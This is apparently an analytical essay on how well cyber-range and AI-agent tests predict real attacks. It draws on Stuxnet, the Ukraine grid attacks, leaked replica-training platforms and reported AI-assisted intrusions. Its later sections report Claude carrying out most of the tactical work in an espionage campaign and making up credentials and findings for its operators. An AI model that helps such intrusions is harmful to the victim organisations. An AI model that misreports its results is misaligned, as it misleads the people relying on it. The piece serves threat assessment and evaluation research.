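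A range of this type can be no better than the information its builders have about the target. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* describes DOT&E's report for fiscal year 2020. DOT&E found that realistic tests of offensive tools were not routine or rigorous enough to give commanders confidence in the tools, and it wanted testers to have better intelligence on the targets and their defences. Test results also go out of date, because the adversary can repair a flaw at any time. In 2019 General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said the command's tools rarely lasted six months.

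In the 2023 fiscal year, DOT&E reported that the Pentagon was still developing most offensive tools without formal operational testing, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. Only a small subset got a realistic assessment. DOT&E warned that the others might fail when needed, or leave commanders less sure how far their effects would reach and how long they would last.

In the most recent edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* still calls for more investment in realism, including "target representative networks" and people to play the opposing force. It also says that the Pentagon needs ranges that can generate both harmless and malicious traffic. Without such traffic, attackers can find what matters too easily, and defenders can spot attackers too easily.

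There is even less evidence about the larger systems that direct cyber operations. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* covers the tools and platforms that Cyber Command is assembling for attack and defence. Nobody carried out an operational test of the whole architecture in the 2025 fiscal year, and most tests of its parts examined whether they could withstand a cyberattack. DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary judgement of the architecture's effectiveness. The tools may still work, but the public record offers little support for confident claims about how they would perform abroad.

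For other weapons, the Pentagon can check simulations against physical tests, and DOT&E wants testers to keep doing so. The Navy found that its model for a new class of refuelling ship couldn't realistically predict damage from underwater weapons, and it didn't fully approve the model for that use. A range that imitates a foreign network is much harder to check, because the equivalent test would be an attack on the real network.

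The Pentagon can compare a replica of its own network with the original. In 2023 its operational testing office, DOT&E, was sponsoring a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems that control American nuclear forces, so that red teams could try things that would be difficult on the working systems. DOT&E planned to validate the copy before using it to assess new defences. The copy's builders had access to the original systems, which people building a replica of a foreign system usually lack.

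## State operations rehearsed on replicas

Some governments have built copies of foreign systems, practised on them, and then attacked the originals. These operations are the most direct evidence on whether success against one's own systems leads to success against foreign ones, but very few are public. They differ from most AI tests because the attacker picks the target first and then builds the test to match it. Whether an attack that works on the copy also works on the original depends largely on what the builders couldn't copy and what the owner changed afterwards.

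### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. News organisations have reported that the United States and Israel were jointly responsible.

In January 2011, The New York Times reported that Israel had tested Stuxnet at Dimona, its own nuclear site, on centrifuges "virtually identical" to Iran's. An American expert quoted in that report credited the malware's effectiveness to the tests, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. SecurityWeek reports that a later book by David Sanger says the United States built replicas of the P-1, the type of centrifuge Iran had bought from the Pakistani nuclear chief A. Q. Khan. Sanger was also one of the reporters on the 2011 article, so the two accounts aren't fully independent. American and Israeli officials generally refuse to discuss what happened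 at Dimona.

The attackers also needed to know how Iran had arranged its centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions of Stuxnet, which attacked different control systems at Natanz. The earlier version relied on so many details of the plant that any change to the configuration could have made it ineffective. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group, so a replica based on older intelligence would no longer have matched the plant. Langner thinks the attackers must have expected this change.

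In 2009 the attackers switched to a much simpler version. Langner suggests that the first version may have achieved nothing, or that somebody may just have wanted to try something new.

Estimates of the damage are fairly consistent, but the evidence behind them is weak. The New York Times put the loss at roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges. According to an article published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and probably slowed the programme by only a year or so. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that up to 10% of these centrifuges broke each year in normal use, and that the plant's design let staff replace them quickly. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, though it stayed far below what the machines were designed for.

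If 1,000 centrifuges were a fifth of the total, Iran had about 5,000 and could have lost 500 in an ordinary year. The reported loss would then equal two such years of breakages, which is a lot but doesn't rule out other causes. Langner adds that outsiders don't know how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have been unrelated to Stuxnet.

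The tests at Dimona seem to have correctly predicted that the malware could break centrifuges. They couldn't show how long the damage would delay Iran, because that depended on how many spare centrifuges Iran had and how quickly its crews could make repairs.

The centrifuge tests also couldn't show where else Stuxnet would go. It spread to computers far from Natanz, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) attributes the escape to a programming error. Langner calls that explanation a popular misconception and notes that the later version was designed to copy itself between machines. Whichever account is right, the spread depended on computers and people outside the plant, which a test on centrifuges doesn't include.

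Analysts also disagree about how far others could repeat the operation. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Lindsay argues that the difficulty of building such a weapon makes attack harder and defence easier than people had assumed. He thinks cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Langner accepts that Stuxnet fitted only one target, but considers its methods generic and doesn't think attackers need a state's resources to reuse them. These views are partly compatible, because the makers' experience would have helped them build the next weapon even though the finished one wouldn't have worked at another plant.

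### North Korea and the air gap

The United States tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear weapons programme at about the same time, according to a Reuters report carried in The Star, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015). IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* explains that the attempt failed because agents couldn't get physical access to the programme's isolated computers. A commentator on the website Lawfare cautioned that the Reuters report had much thinner sourcing than the first press accounts of Stuxnet.

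If the report is accurate, the quality of the rehearsal made no difference. The malware might have worked on North Korean equipment, but nobody managed to deliver it. A test that starts with the attacker already connected to the target can't reveal this kind of failure.

The first version of Stuxnet had to cross a similar barrier. Langner concludes that someone had to install it on a computer at the plant or pass on an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick. He thinks the attackers may have made the later version copy itself because they had lost their direct route through authorised staff, or had never had one for that part of the plant. Because of the air gap at Natanz, the attackers needed people as well as software. The two cases suggest that an air gap is a much stronger obstacle in a country where a foreign intelligence service can't recruit or deceive the right people.

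An air gap also makes it hard for attackers to see what is happening and correct their mistakes. This could matter a good deal for AI agents. AISI reported that the Astra models broke into Zero Energy by forming hypotheses and testing them, which requires seeing how the target responds. An agent cut off from the target would have to test its hypotheses on a replica, unless someone carried a working copy of the agent into the isolated network.

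### Ukraine's power grid and Triton

Hackers caused power cuts in Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Maschmeyer attributes both to Sandworm, which he links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In the first attack, the hackers entered commands by hand and cut off 230,000 people for up to six hours. For the second, they developed malware that could carry out the attack semi-autonomously. It cut power from a substation near Kyiv shortly before midnight on 17 December, and the grid company restored supply in 75 minutes. *Anatomy of an attack* (2018) calls the malware's direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what it could have done.

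Sandworm may have intended the power cut as only a first step, as Joe Slowik argues in a 2019 paper for the industrial security firm Dragos. The hackers also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. According to SecurityWeek's summary of his view, they hoped to cause wider outages and physical destruction. But Maschmeyer, citing Slowik, reports that they had made a basic mistake with the relays' addresses, so the equipment could not interpret their commands.

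Slowik infers this aim from the malware and the order of events, and he could be wrong. A Ukrainian official told Maschmeyer that the attack may have been meant to cause distress just before Christmas. If so, it came closer to succeeding, although most people in Kyiv were asleep at the time.

How much Sandworm practised on similar equipment isn't publicly known. A trial against a real device would probably have exposed the addressing mistake, because the commands would have failed there too. The 2016 attack may therefore reflect too little rehearsal, so it's only weak evidence that success in a good rehearsal wouldn't carry over to the real target.

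The Triton incident of 2017 is a better example of failure despite testing. Attackers used the Triton malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia against its safety controllers, computers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. The security firm FireEye investigated and published its findings that December. It concluded that the attackers had built and tested Triton beforehand, on equipment that few people can get, because they used it soon after they reached the safety system. But some of the controllers detected a fault and safely shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

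The attackers evidently knew this type of controller well, since they could reprogram it. The failure came from how the controllers behaved while running a working plant. A laboratory copy may not reproduce that behavior, even with the right hardware.

### Old systems, bespoke hardware and inside knowledge

Legacy systems helped the attackers in some ways and hindered them in others. Iran's centrifuges followed a European design from around 1970 that Khan had stolen and sold, so other countries could obtain it and build copies. A new, secret design would have been harder to rehearse against. In Ukraine, old software made at least one attack easier. In 2017, Sandworm spread NotPetya, malware that destroyed data, through the servers of a Ukrainian accounting software company that had not updated them since February 2013.

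Old equipment limited the damage from the attack on Ukraine's grid. The hackers took over the computers, but staff restored power by switching to manual control, which their Soviet-era facilities still allowed. A test that ends when the agent controls the computers would have recorded a complete success, even though the owners could do without those computers for a while.

The main effect of custom hardware was to delay the attackers. Natanz had an unusual protection system that kept the plant running while individual centrifuges broke, and its software looked to Langner like Iran's own work, so buying the same centrifuges would not have been enough to copy the plant. By October 2014, Sandworm had found a flaw that gave it access to the software operators use to control Ukraine's grid, but by Maschmeyer's account it took another 14 months to learn how to cause a power cut with that access.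 Many industrial facilities in Ukraine rely on Russian technology, so a grid less familiar to Sandworm would probably have taken longer. An agent that completes AISI's Cooling Tower range may still need to do most of this learning at a particular plant.

Inside knowledge of the target made the biggest difference in the known cases. Langner found that the planners of the attack on Natanz were extremely well informed about the plant. The hackers who disabled computers at Ukraine's election commission a few days before the 2014 presidential election knew less about their target and overlooked its backups. The commission recovered in time, and the vote went ahead normally.

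Some of the missing knowledge was about people. The grid company that Sandworm attacked in 2016 recovered much faster than those hit in 2015, partly because it had learned from the earlier attack. The builders of a replica can copy machines from diagrams and stolen files, but they would have to guess how foreign operators would react.

### Leaked plans for copies of foreign networks

Leaked files suggest that states pay for replicas. In March 2023, news organisations including The Guardian and Der Spiegel published reports on internal files from NTC Vulkan, a contractor in Moscow. One of its projects was a system for training operatives to attack the computers that run railways, airports and shipping. The reporters couldn't establish whether anyone had used Vulkan's tools in a real attack, and they reported little about how closely the practice systems matched any foreign original.

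The Record's *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure* describes Expedition Cloud, a platform that the company CyberPeace built to let attackers practise on copies of "the real network environments" of China's main opponents around the South China Sea and Indochina. The planned copies include power, energy transmission and transport networks. One team maps the copied network and another attacks it, while the platform records every action so that analysts can replay the attack and compare methods. The leaked documents came from an unsecured server, and independent experts had high confidence that they were authentic.

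The analysts disagree about who ordered the platform. NetAskari, which first reported on the files in *Critical strike*, names China's Ministry of Public Security as the client, partly because the files include a contact list from one of the ministry's departments. The Record says the documents don't identify the client and that CyberPeace may have sold the platform to several. The Record's caution seems right, because the written requirements that NetAskari found have no letterhead or signature. Still, the experts The Record consulted had no doubt that some part of the Chinese state was involved.

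It is also unclear whether the rehearsals include a defender. The Record found no role specified for one, but NetAskari says a design diagram lists "red/blue team confrontations", in which the blue team normally defends. If the operators practise mainly against passive copies, their results will have the same weakness as scores from an undefended cyber range.

Earlier research by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, had warned that Chinese hackers might practise on replicas of their targets' networks. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told The Record that hackers could break into a network and map it, their colleagues could build a copy, and a practised team could return later and move through the original much faster. Because the first break-in comes before the rehearsal in this scenario, the replica may help to predict what happens on the second visit,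 but not the chance of getting in the first time.

The leaked files contain almost no information about results. They don't describe specific missions, and NetAskari dates the design to around 2021. Neither report shows how accurate the copies are, or whether anyone who trained on them later attacked the real network. The leaks are good evidence that a state customer thinks replicas are worth having. That is some reason to believe replicas help, but governments also buy things that don't work.

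Cary thinks the eventual aim is to automate attacks. Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range that NATO uses for exercises, likewise said that detailed records of attacks could be used to train AI. Unlike the agents that AISI and OpenAI test, an AI trained this way would have practised on a copy of one particular target. Its score on the copy should predict success against that target better than a general test score would, provided the copy is accurate and the owner hasn't changed the real system much.

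### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Maschmeyer offers a general explanation for why operations like those in Ukraine disappoint. He argues that cyber operations are a form of subversion, meaning that they secretly use an adversary's own systems to do it harm. To succeed, attackers have to find weaknesses in a system that someone else designed, exploit them unnoticed, gain control, and keep it until they produce the effect they want. According to Maschmeyer, this work forces them to trade off three things:

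- speed, or the time from starting an operation to producing its effects
- intensity, which combines how severe the effects are with how many targets they reach
- control over the target system and over the effects themselves

Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are more likely to be discovered. Those who want larger effects need wider or deeper access, which is slower to get and easier to notice. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. Maschmeyer calls this a trilemma because attackers can maximise at most two of speed, effect and control.

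He tests the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Hackers overlooked the backups |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without power for up to six hours | Victims noticed the intrusion months earlier but didn't act |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv without power for 75 minutes | Attack on the protective devices failed |
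| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | Spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected | Spread only as intended |

Maschmeyer thinks NotPetya is the only one of these operations that measurably weakened Ukraine, cutting its economic output that year by about 0.5%. It also shows that a small trial on real victims can fail to predict how far a larger attack will spread. A few weeks earlier, Sandworm had sent different malware through the same accounting software and infected 134 victims, which one Ukrainian expert took to be a trial run. NotPetya then spread to hundreds of thousands of machines, much further than its makers had apparently expected, and hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

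The five cases fit the theory but support it only weakly. Sandworm carried out four of them, all five targeted the same country, and none tests the prediction that extra speed alone reduces both intensity and control. The 31 months given for the 2016 attack also start from the same emails as the 19 months for the 2015 attack. Sandworm needed only 12 more months after the first power cut to prepare the second, so the more ambitious attack looks slower mainly because Maschmeyer counts the earlier preparation twice. Counting only the 12 months would understate the preparation, since Sandworm was building on what it had already learned.

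Maschmeyer replies that Ukraine should have been an easy case for Russia. The two countries have similar languages and cultures, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and Sandworm had years to improve. If Russia struggled there, he expects attackers to struggle more elsewhere.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that the trade-offs exist but thinks Maschmeyer draws too much from them. He wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable, because some attackers hide carefully and others hardly bother. He also objects that studying operations one at a time misses their combined effect, and that a single operation can reach a huge number of victims. In the SolarWinds intrusion, Russian spies gained access to 18,000 organisations through one company's software and exploited over a hundred of them.

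Maschmeyer (2022) answers in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that secrecy is already part of the theory, because the effort to stay hidden is one cause of the trade-offs. He adds that SolarWinds was espionage, while the theory covers only operations that disrupt or damage something. This also limits the theory's relevance to AI-run espionage. He argues that the consequences of larger attacks are harder to control, which makes such attacks less useful to a state with a definite goal.

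Healey and Maschmeyer's most important disagreement for predicting success abroad is about how cyber operations compare with conventional weapons. Healey says that bomber crews in the Second World War also had to balance speed, intensity and control. Maschmeyer answers that a bomb has a fixed destructive power that engineers can calculate in advance, whatever the target. A cyber operation's power isn't fixed, because it works through the target's own systems. This is a good reason to expect home tests of cyber tools to transfer less well than home tests of bombs. But a bomb's effect also depends on whether the crew gets past the defences and hits the right building.

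Healey also cites Nitro Zeus, an American plan to shut down Iran's air defences, communications and power grid in a war. The United States never carried out the plan, and Maschmeyer replies that nobody can therefore know which of these systems it would have shut down.

A more recent objection comes from inside the American military. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Neslony (2026) draws on more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations to argue that the trade-off between speed, control and intensity comes from how US Cyber Command was built and is "not a law of physics". He says a few dozen elite operators, who can write and adapt their own tools during an operation, consistently achieve all three together. He proposes building their skills into software, including AI agents, that ordinary operators can use.

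Neslony's evidence is his own experience, which readers can't check. His main examples also differ from Maschmeyer's. Finding a hostage's location within 30 minutes is valuable, but it doesn't involve damaging a power station. Neslony himself expects operations like Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid to take months or years.

The two positions are closer than they appear, because Maschmeyer's trade-offs hold only when all else is equal. A more skilled attacker could do better on all three measures and still have to trade one against another. So the trilemma doesn't imply that AI agents will be slow. Maschmeyer still expects the trade-offs to survive AI, partly because defenders will use it to detect intrusions. Healey doubts that more than a small minority of defenders will be able to afford this.

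Most AI cyber tests measure how fast an agent works and how far it gets, but they seldom measure the third part of the trilemma, whether the effects would stay within the intended target. An agent as uncontrolled as NotPetya could therefore get full marks on an isolated range.

### Secret operations and famous ones

The known cases are a poor sample of what states have done. An operation becomes public if it goes wrong, causes visible damage, or someone leaks it. Someone uploaded the first version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner thinks researchers might never have identified it without the later, more conspicuous version. Similar operations may have succeeded elsewhere while the victims blamed faulty equipment.

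Other operations must have failed without becoming public. The attempt on North Korea became known only after about five years, through unnamed sources, and an attacker who never gets in leaves investigators little evidence.

Secrecy can therefore make rehearsed operations look either less or more successful than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states carry out 20 such operations and ten succeed, a success rate of 50%. If most successes look like accidents, the public might hear about only two successes and five failures, and the rate would appear to be 29%. If successes make news because they destroy equipment, the public might hear about eight successes and only two failures, and the rate would appear to be 80%. The published record doesn't show which bias is stronger.

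This is a particular problem for Maschmeyer's theory because investigators found all five of the operations he studied. He counts early discovery as a loss of control, so a powerful, well-controlled operation that was never noticed would be evidence against his theory, but it couldn't appear in his sample. His finding that attackers struggle to combine these qualities may partly reflect which attacks are discovered.

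A state that keeps records could avoid much of this bias by comparing how often a team succeeded on the copy of a network, as logged by a platform like Expedition Cloud, with its own reports of what happened on the real one. Doing this over many operations would directly measure how often success in rehearsal carries over to the real target, but no government is known to have published such a comparison.

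## Observed intrusions by attackers using AI

Governments don't publish comparisons of rehearsals with operations, but companies and official agencies have begun to describe real attacks that used AI. In these cases, nobody had prepared the network for a test, the owner hadn't consented, and the attackers could choose whom to attack and when to give up. Reports of these attacks can therefore show which obstacles stop attackers in practice, which testers can only guess.

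The main gap in the evidence from observed intrusions is the number of attempts. Hardly anyone counts them, so a success rate can rarely be calculated. Many victims never notice a failed attack, and a blocked login looks much the same whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent tried it. Attackers know about their own failures but have no reason to publish them.

AI developers can see some failed attempts, but only those that involve their own models and that they detect. Anthropic, for example, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but a single account may have been used to attack dozens of organisations or none.

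### Anthropic's report on a Chinese espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

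People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start an attack and which data to take. Based on the speed and pattern of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. The 10% to 20% done by people may have been disproportionately important, because a few minutes of good judgement can keep an agent from spending hours on a hopeless target.

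Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most tests don't reveal this problem, because a grader checks the flag and the agent isn't penalized for false claims. An attacker on a foreign network has no grader, and acting on a false claim wastes time and may alert the network's owner. ARTEMIS had a similar weakness on the university network.

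If "a handful" means three to six, the group succeeded against 10% to 20% of its targets. This probably underestimates what the same people and agents could have achieved. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over ten days, which may have stopped attacks that would have succeeded. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it may also have missed some intrusions.

Anthropic was in effect an active defender for organisations that had never hired it. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines doesn't face this defender, and neither does an agent on a cyber range.

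### Later campaigns with a count of targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives the number of targets for several of them.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Successes described |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" |
| French-speaking hacktivist, 2026 | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
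| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | About 50 | Three |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Mail taken from at least eight |

The hacktivist, a single person who attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, has the clearest record. The hacktivist gained access to 14 of 42 targets, a success rate of at least a third. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were the most notable it had found, and it warns that they aren't typical. A campaign that failed would probably not have been notable, so these rates are likely higher than the average for attackers using AI.

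It is also unclear what should count as an attempt. The Russian group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and its success rate depends on whether a scan counts as an attempt. Successes are hard to count too. Criminals linked to a collective called ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, which could count as one success or about 200.

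The figures for the Hunan group provide little information about foreign targets in particular. The group's automated agents surveyed foreign governments, and Anthropic describes the theft of citizens' records from one agency in Southeast Asia. But Anthropic also reports that the operators directed all their hands-on work at victims in China. The list of about 50 organisations therefore mixes serious attempts with targets that received much less attention.

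Two of these attackers first tested exploits on their own systems, much as an evaluator would. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and tried it on a laboratory copy. The exploit then worked on at least four victims' websites. This supports the expectation that exploits transfer well between copies of the same software, though nobody has reported how many websites this one failed on.

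The Hunan group found new flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It also developed working exploits for several kinds of network equipment and tried to use exploits against the same kinds of equipment at several governments. Anthropic doesn't report the results of those attempts, which are the part of the case most relevant to foreign state targets.

### Amazon's report on an attacker who moved on

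AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money and with no known link to a state. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which control traffic and remote access at the edge of an organisation's network, in more than 55 countries. Amazon's security staff could see the attacker's failures unusually well because the attacker had left plans, notes and victims' data on a publicly accessible server.

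The attacker got in through management pages that the devices' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. This did not require a flaw in the devices' software. AI services helped the attacker plan the campaign and write its tools. AWS thinks work on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

The attacker compromised more than 600 devices in 39 days, but AWS doesn't say how many the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. It would be about 10% if the attacker tried 6,000 devices and about 0.1% if the attacker tried 600,000. AWS also found signs that some victims owned several of the devices, so there were probably fewer than 600 victim organisations. The attacker then took over the central account systems of several of these organisations.

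The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes, owners had patched services or closed connections, or the flaws didn't apply to the victim's version of the software. The attacker had entered one organisation's network, but the final assessment was that its most important systems were "well-protected". The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim when it met better defences.

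These failures are only partly evidence about AI. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but a person with low to medium skill had to carry them out and struggled when the network didn't match the plan. The retest of RAND's challenges showed that an agent that runs its own commands can succeed where people following a chatbot's advice fail. A more autonomous agent might have got further on some of these networks, although it would have faced the same patches and closed connections.

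The attacker's AI-written plans included expected success rates. Comparing those rates with the outcomes in the notes would directly test how well an AI model predicts its user's success against foreign targets, but AWS hasn't published such a comparison.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

Individual cases can't show whether AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. The best public source on the trend is the NCSC, which sees incidents across Britain but has published few numbers. Three news reports by Alexander Martin in autumn 2026 seem at first to conflict on the trend.

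On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC now said a marked rise had begun in September.

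The reports conflict less than they seem to. The first two compare attacks with the number of newly found flaws, which had grown enormously. The third covers attacks that use AI, whatever weakness they exploit, and those could rise sharply while still growing more slowly than the discovery of flaws. It also takes time to investigate incidents and connect them, so a rise that began in September could easily have been undetected on September 22.

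The NCSC gives its own account in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). According to Martin, organisations in several sectors reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that developers originally made for red teams. The attackers combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such framework to breach the European Commission in October, so the victims weren't all small or obscure.

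None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thinks the tools gave attackers no ability they couldn't already have obtained. But the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, because the frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on many targets. This fits the NCSC's broader expectation, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

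The activity was also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. The Russian group in Anthropic's report already had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, alter it. A test that ignores detection would miss the noisy agents' main weakness, but results on detection could quickly go out of date.

The NCSC says that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. But the attackers it describes were mostly using cheaper models and had plenty of easier targets, so this doesn't show that well-protected organisations are safe from the best models.

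The NCSC published no count, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was. Some of it may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. The claim is still credible because organisations across several sectors reported similar incidents, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate, which is also missing for the individual campaigns.

### The lag between test scores and incidents

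New test scores come from models that most attackers can't yet use. In every cyber case Anthropic described in September 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models, which had stronger safeguards. The incidents of early and mid-2026 are therefore evidence about models that were older or weaker than those then setting records on cyber ranges.

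AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so open models might have been expected to reach a similar level roughly between August and November. The rise that the NCSC reports began in September, within that range, but attackers also gained better frameworks and a market in stolen access during the same period, so the timing doesn't establish the cause.

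Reporting adds a further delay. Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign about two months after detecting it, and its 2026 report includes operations from up to nine months earlier. The lack of a comparable visible rise in September was almost no evidence about whether the latest test results would transfer, because few attackers had those models and few of their attacks would have become public so soon.

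To check a test's predictions, an analyst should therefore compare a model's score with incidents several months later, once attackers have a model of similar ability. Even then, the comparison is difficult because defenders react to the same test results. Martin's November report notes that Linux kernel developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. If such work prevents attacks, a correct warning could be followed by fewer incidents than it predicted.

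It is uncertain how much defenders gain from the interval. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers will benefit more from AI at first, because they can usually see whether an attack worked, whereas a mistaken defensive change may shut down the system it should protect. Martin's September report quotes him as calling this "an inconvenient truth". *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, in which AI defenders made every server unreachable, supports his point about defence. The findings Claude invented suggest that attackers can't always tell whether an attack worked, at least when they rely on an agent's own reports.

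In its annual review, the NCSC expects the long-term structural advantage to stay with defenders, who own their systems and can monitor and change them. The two positions are compatible if defenders need time to use that advantage. The agency still thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

The lag is also why governments can't wait for incidents before acting on tests. When the NCSC responded to Zero Energy in December, it warned about an ability that most attackers probably didn't yet have.

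### Attempts against operational technology

The best-documented attempted attack on operational technology (OT) was at the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine those about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes the findings from more than 350 items.

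The attacker broke into the utility's IT network in January 2026. While surveying it, Claude found a server that connected the IT and industrial (OT) systems and identified it as important, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude tried to log in to the server and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the OT network.

The case suggests that general-purpose models can help an attacker recognise industrial equipment, which used to require some specialist knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened next, because a password stopped the attempt before the model had to work out how the plant operated. Dragos also reports that it hasn't seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously and that the models added no new OT-specific capability.

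In August 2026, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned of a campaign against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. They said the attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. They described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, and didn't say who was responsible. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, summarises it as mostly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

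*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) also mentions intrusions at dozens of American water utilities that summer. Officials suspected Iranian involvement, but the article doesn't link the intrusions to AI, so they shouldn't count as evidence about attackers' use of it.

Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, told Greig that the reconnaissance was the first half of an operation and that the second half would take little effort. A 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid gives some reason to doubt this. Sandworm cut the power near Kyiv, but its attack on the protective relays failed because of a basic mistake. AI may help attackers avoid such mistakes, but the August warning doesn't show that it has.

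Laboratory results look very different. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on tests by the American contractor Booz Allen in an isolated operational technology (OT) laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised machine at the network's edge to the industrial control network.

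The contrast with Monterrey is a poor measure of how badly OT tests transfer. The two cases are nine months apart, and the models improved a great deal in between. Booz Allen's 16 minutes are also counted from a machine that was already compromised, and the test's builders decided what stood between that machine and the controllers. A single strong password might have stopped Booz Allen's agents too, or they might have found a way around the server in Monterrey. The field evidence shows only that no published AI-assisted attempt has yet gone as far as the laboratory ones.

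### Whether tests overstate or understate the threat

Some of these intrusions fit the view that tests overstate the threat because real targets are harder. The FortiGate attacker failed against patched machines, and the attacker in Monterrey failed at a login page. Both had already broken into an organisation, but ordinary protections stopped them at the systems that mattered most. A test range with a planted attack path does not reproduce this kind of failure.

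But attackers using AI have also succeeded when the tests of the time would not have predicted it. No model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, until April 2026, yet attackers using Claude had broken into real organisations in September 2025 and into Mexican government networks the following winter. Failure on the range did not rule out real intrusions, because the attackers could choose their targets, people directed the work, and many intrusions need far fewer steps.

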